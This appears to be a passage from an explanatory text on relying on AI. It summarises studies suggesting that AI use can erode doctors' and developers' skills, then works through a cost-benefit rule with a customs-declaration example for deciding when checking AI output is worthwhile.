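Relying on AI may also make people worse at noticing its mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards.

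A drop of six points is large, but the study was not a randomised trial, so the patients might have differed or the doctors might have been busier. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was also below the original rate without AI. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, which suggests that something else might have changed. The doctors were very experienced, so the study does not show what happens to those who learn with AI from the start.

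In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, mostly junior ones, to complete tasks with a programming library they did not know. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a developer needs most to supervise an AI. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

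People who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored better on the quiz than those who had it write everything, but participants chose their own approach, so the two groups might have differed in other ways. The quiz came right after a short task, so the study does not show whether a gap would persist over months of work. Still, the two studies together give users a reason to do some of the work without AI. Lange hopes that people who weigh an AI's answers with their own reasons will keep their skills, but neither study tested this.

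### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays for itself if the losses it prevents are worth more than it costs. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal the error, L the loss if nobody catches it and c the cost of checking. If a user can correct the errors she finds at little expense, she should check when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose an importer uses AI to prepare customs declarations, and five per cent of them contain a mistake that would cost her 2,000 dollars. A bookkeeper charges 40 dollars to check a declaration and catches 60 per cent of the mistakes. Each check prevents an average loss of 60 dollars (0.05 × 0.6 × 2,000), which is more than the bookkeeper's fee, so checking is worthwhile.

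The result depends on the bookkeeper's skill. If she relies on AI for her own work and her detection rate falls to 40 per cent, a check prevents only 40 dollars of losses and no longer saves money overall. The danger is unchanged, because an unchecked declaration still costs the importer 100 dollars on average.

| Choice | Cost of check | Average remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $100 | $100 |
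| Check that catches 60% | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Check that catches 40% | $40 | $60 | $100 |
| Check that catches 10% | $40 | $90 | $130 |

When the best available check catches only 10 per cent of mistakes, the importer should not buy it, but she should not simply accept the AI's work either. If the bookkeeper could prepare a declaration by hand for 90 dollars and almost never made a mistake, that would be cheaper than losing an average of 100 dollars. The importer could also give the AI only shipments on which a mistake would cost at most 500 dollars, which would keep her average loss on those to 25 dollars or less each.

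A third option is to keep the action reversible. Suppose she can correct a declaration later for 100 dollars, and 80 per cent of mistakes are found in time. A mistake then costs an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 2,000, or 480 dollars, and the average loss per declaration falls from 100 dollars to 24. If only 10 per cent are found in time, the average loss falls only to about 90 dollars. Reversibility helps little with mistakes that stay hidden, so for those she has to limit the stakes or keep the work away from the AI.

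The importer also has to estimate p and d. She can get an upper limit on the error rate from a spot-check and a rough detection rate from planted errors. When she is unsure, she should try the rule with several plausible values. If she cannot rule out a very low detection rate, she should choose as if the check did not exist.

The rule compares averages, which can hide a loss she could not survive. If the errors are independent, a 5 per cent error rate over 1,000 declarations means about 50 mistakes and 100,000 dollars in losses. If there is instead a 5 per cent chance that the AI has misunderstood a regulation affecting every declaration, the average loss is the same, but she would lose either nothing or 2 million dollars. She could reduce that risk by having the bookkeeper prepare some of each kind of declaration by hand and compare them with the AI's before sending the rest.
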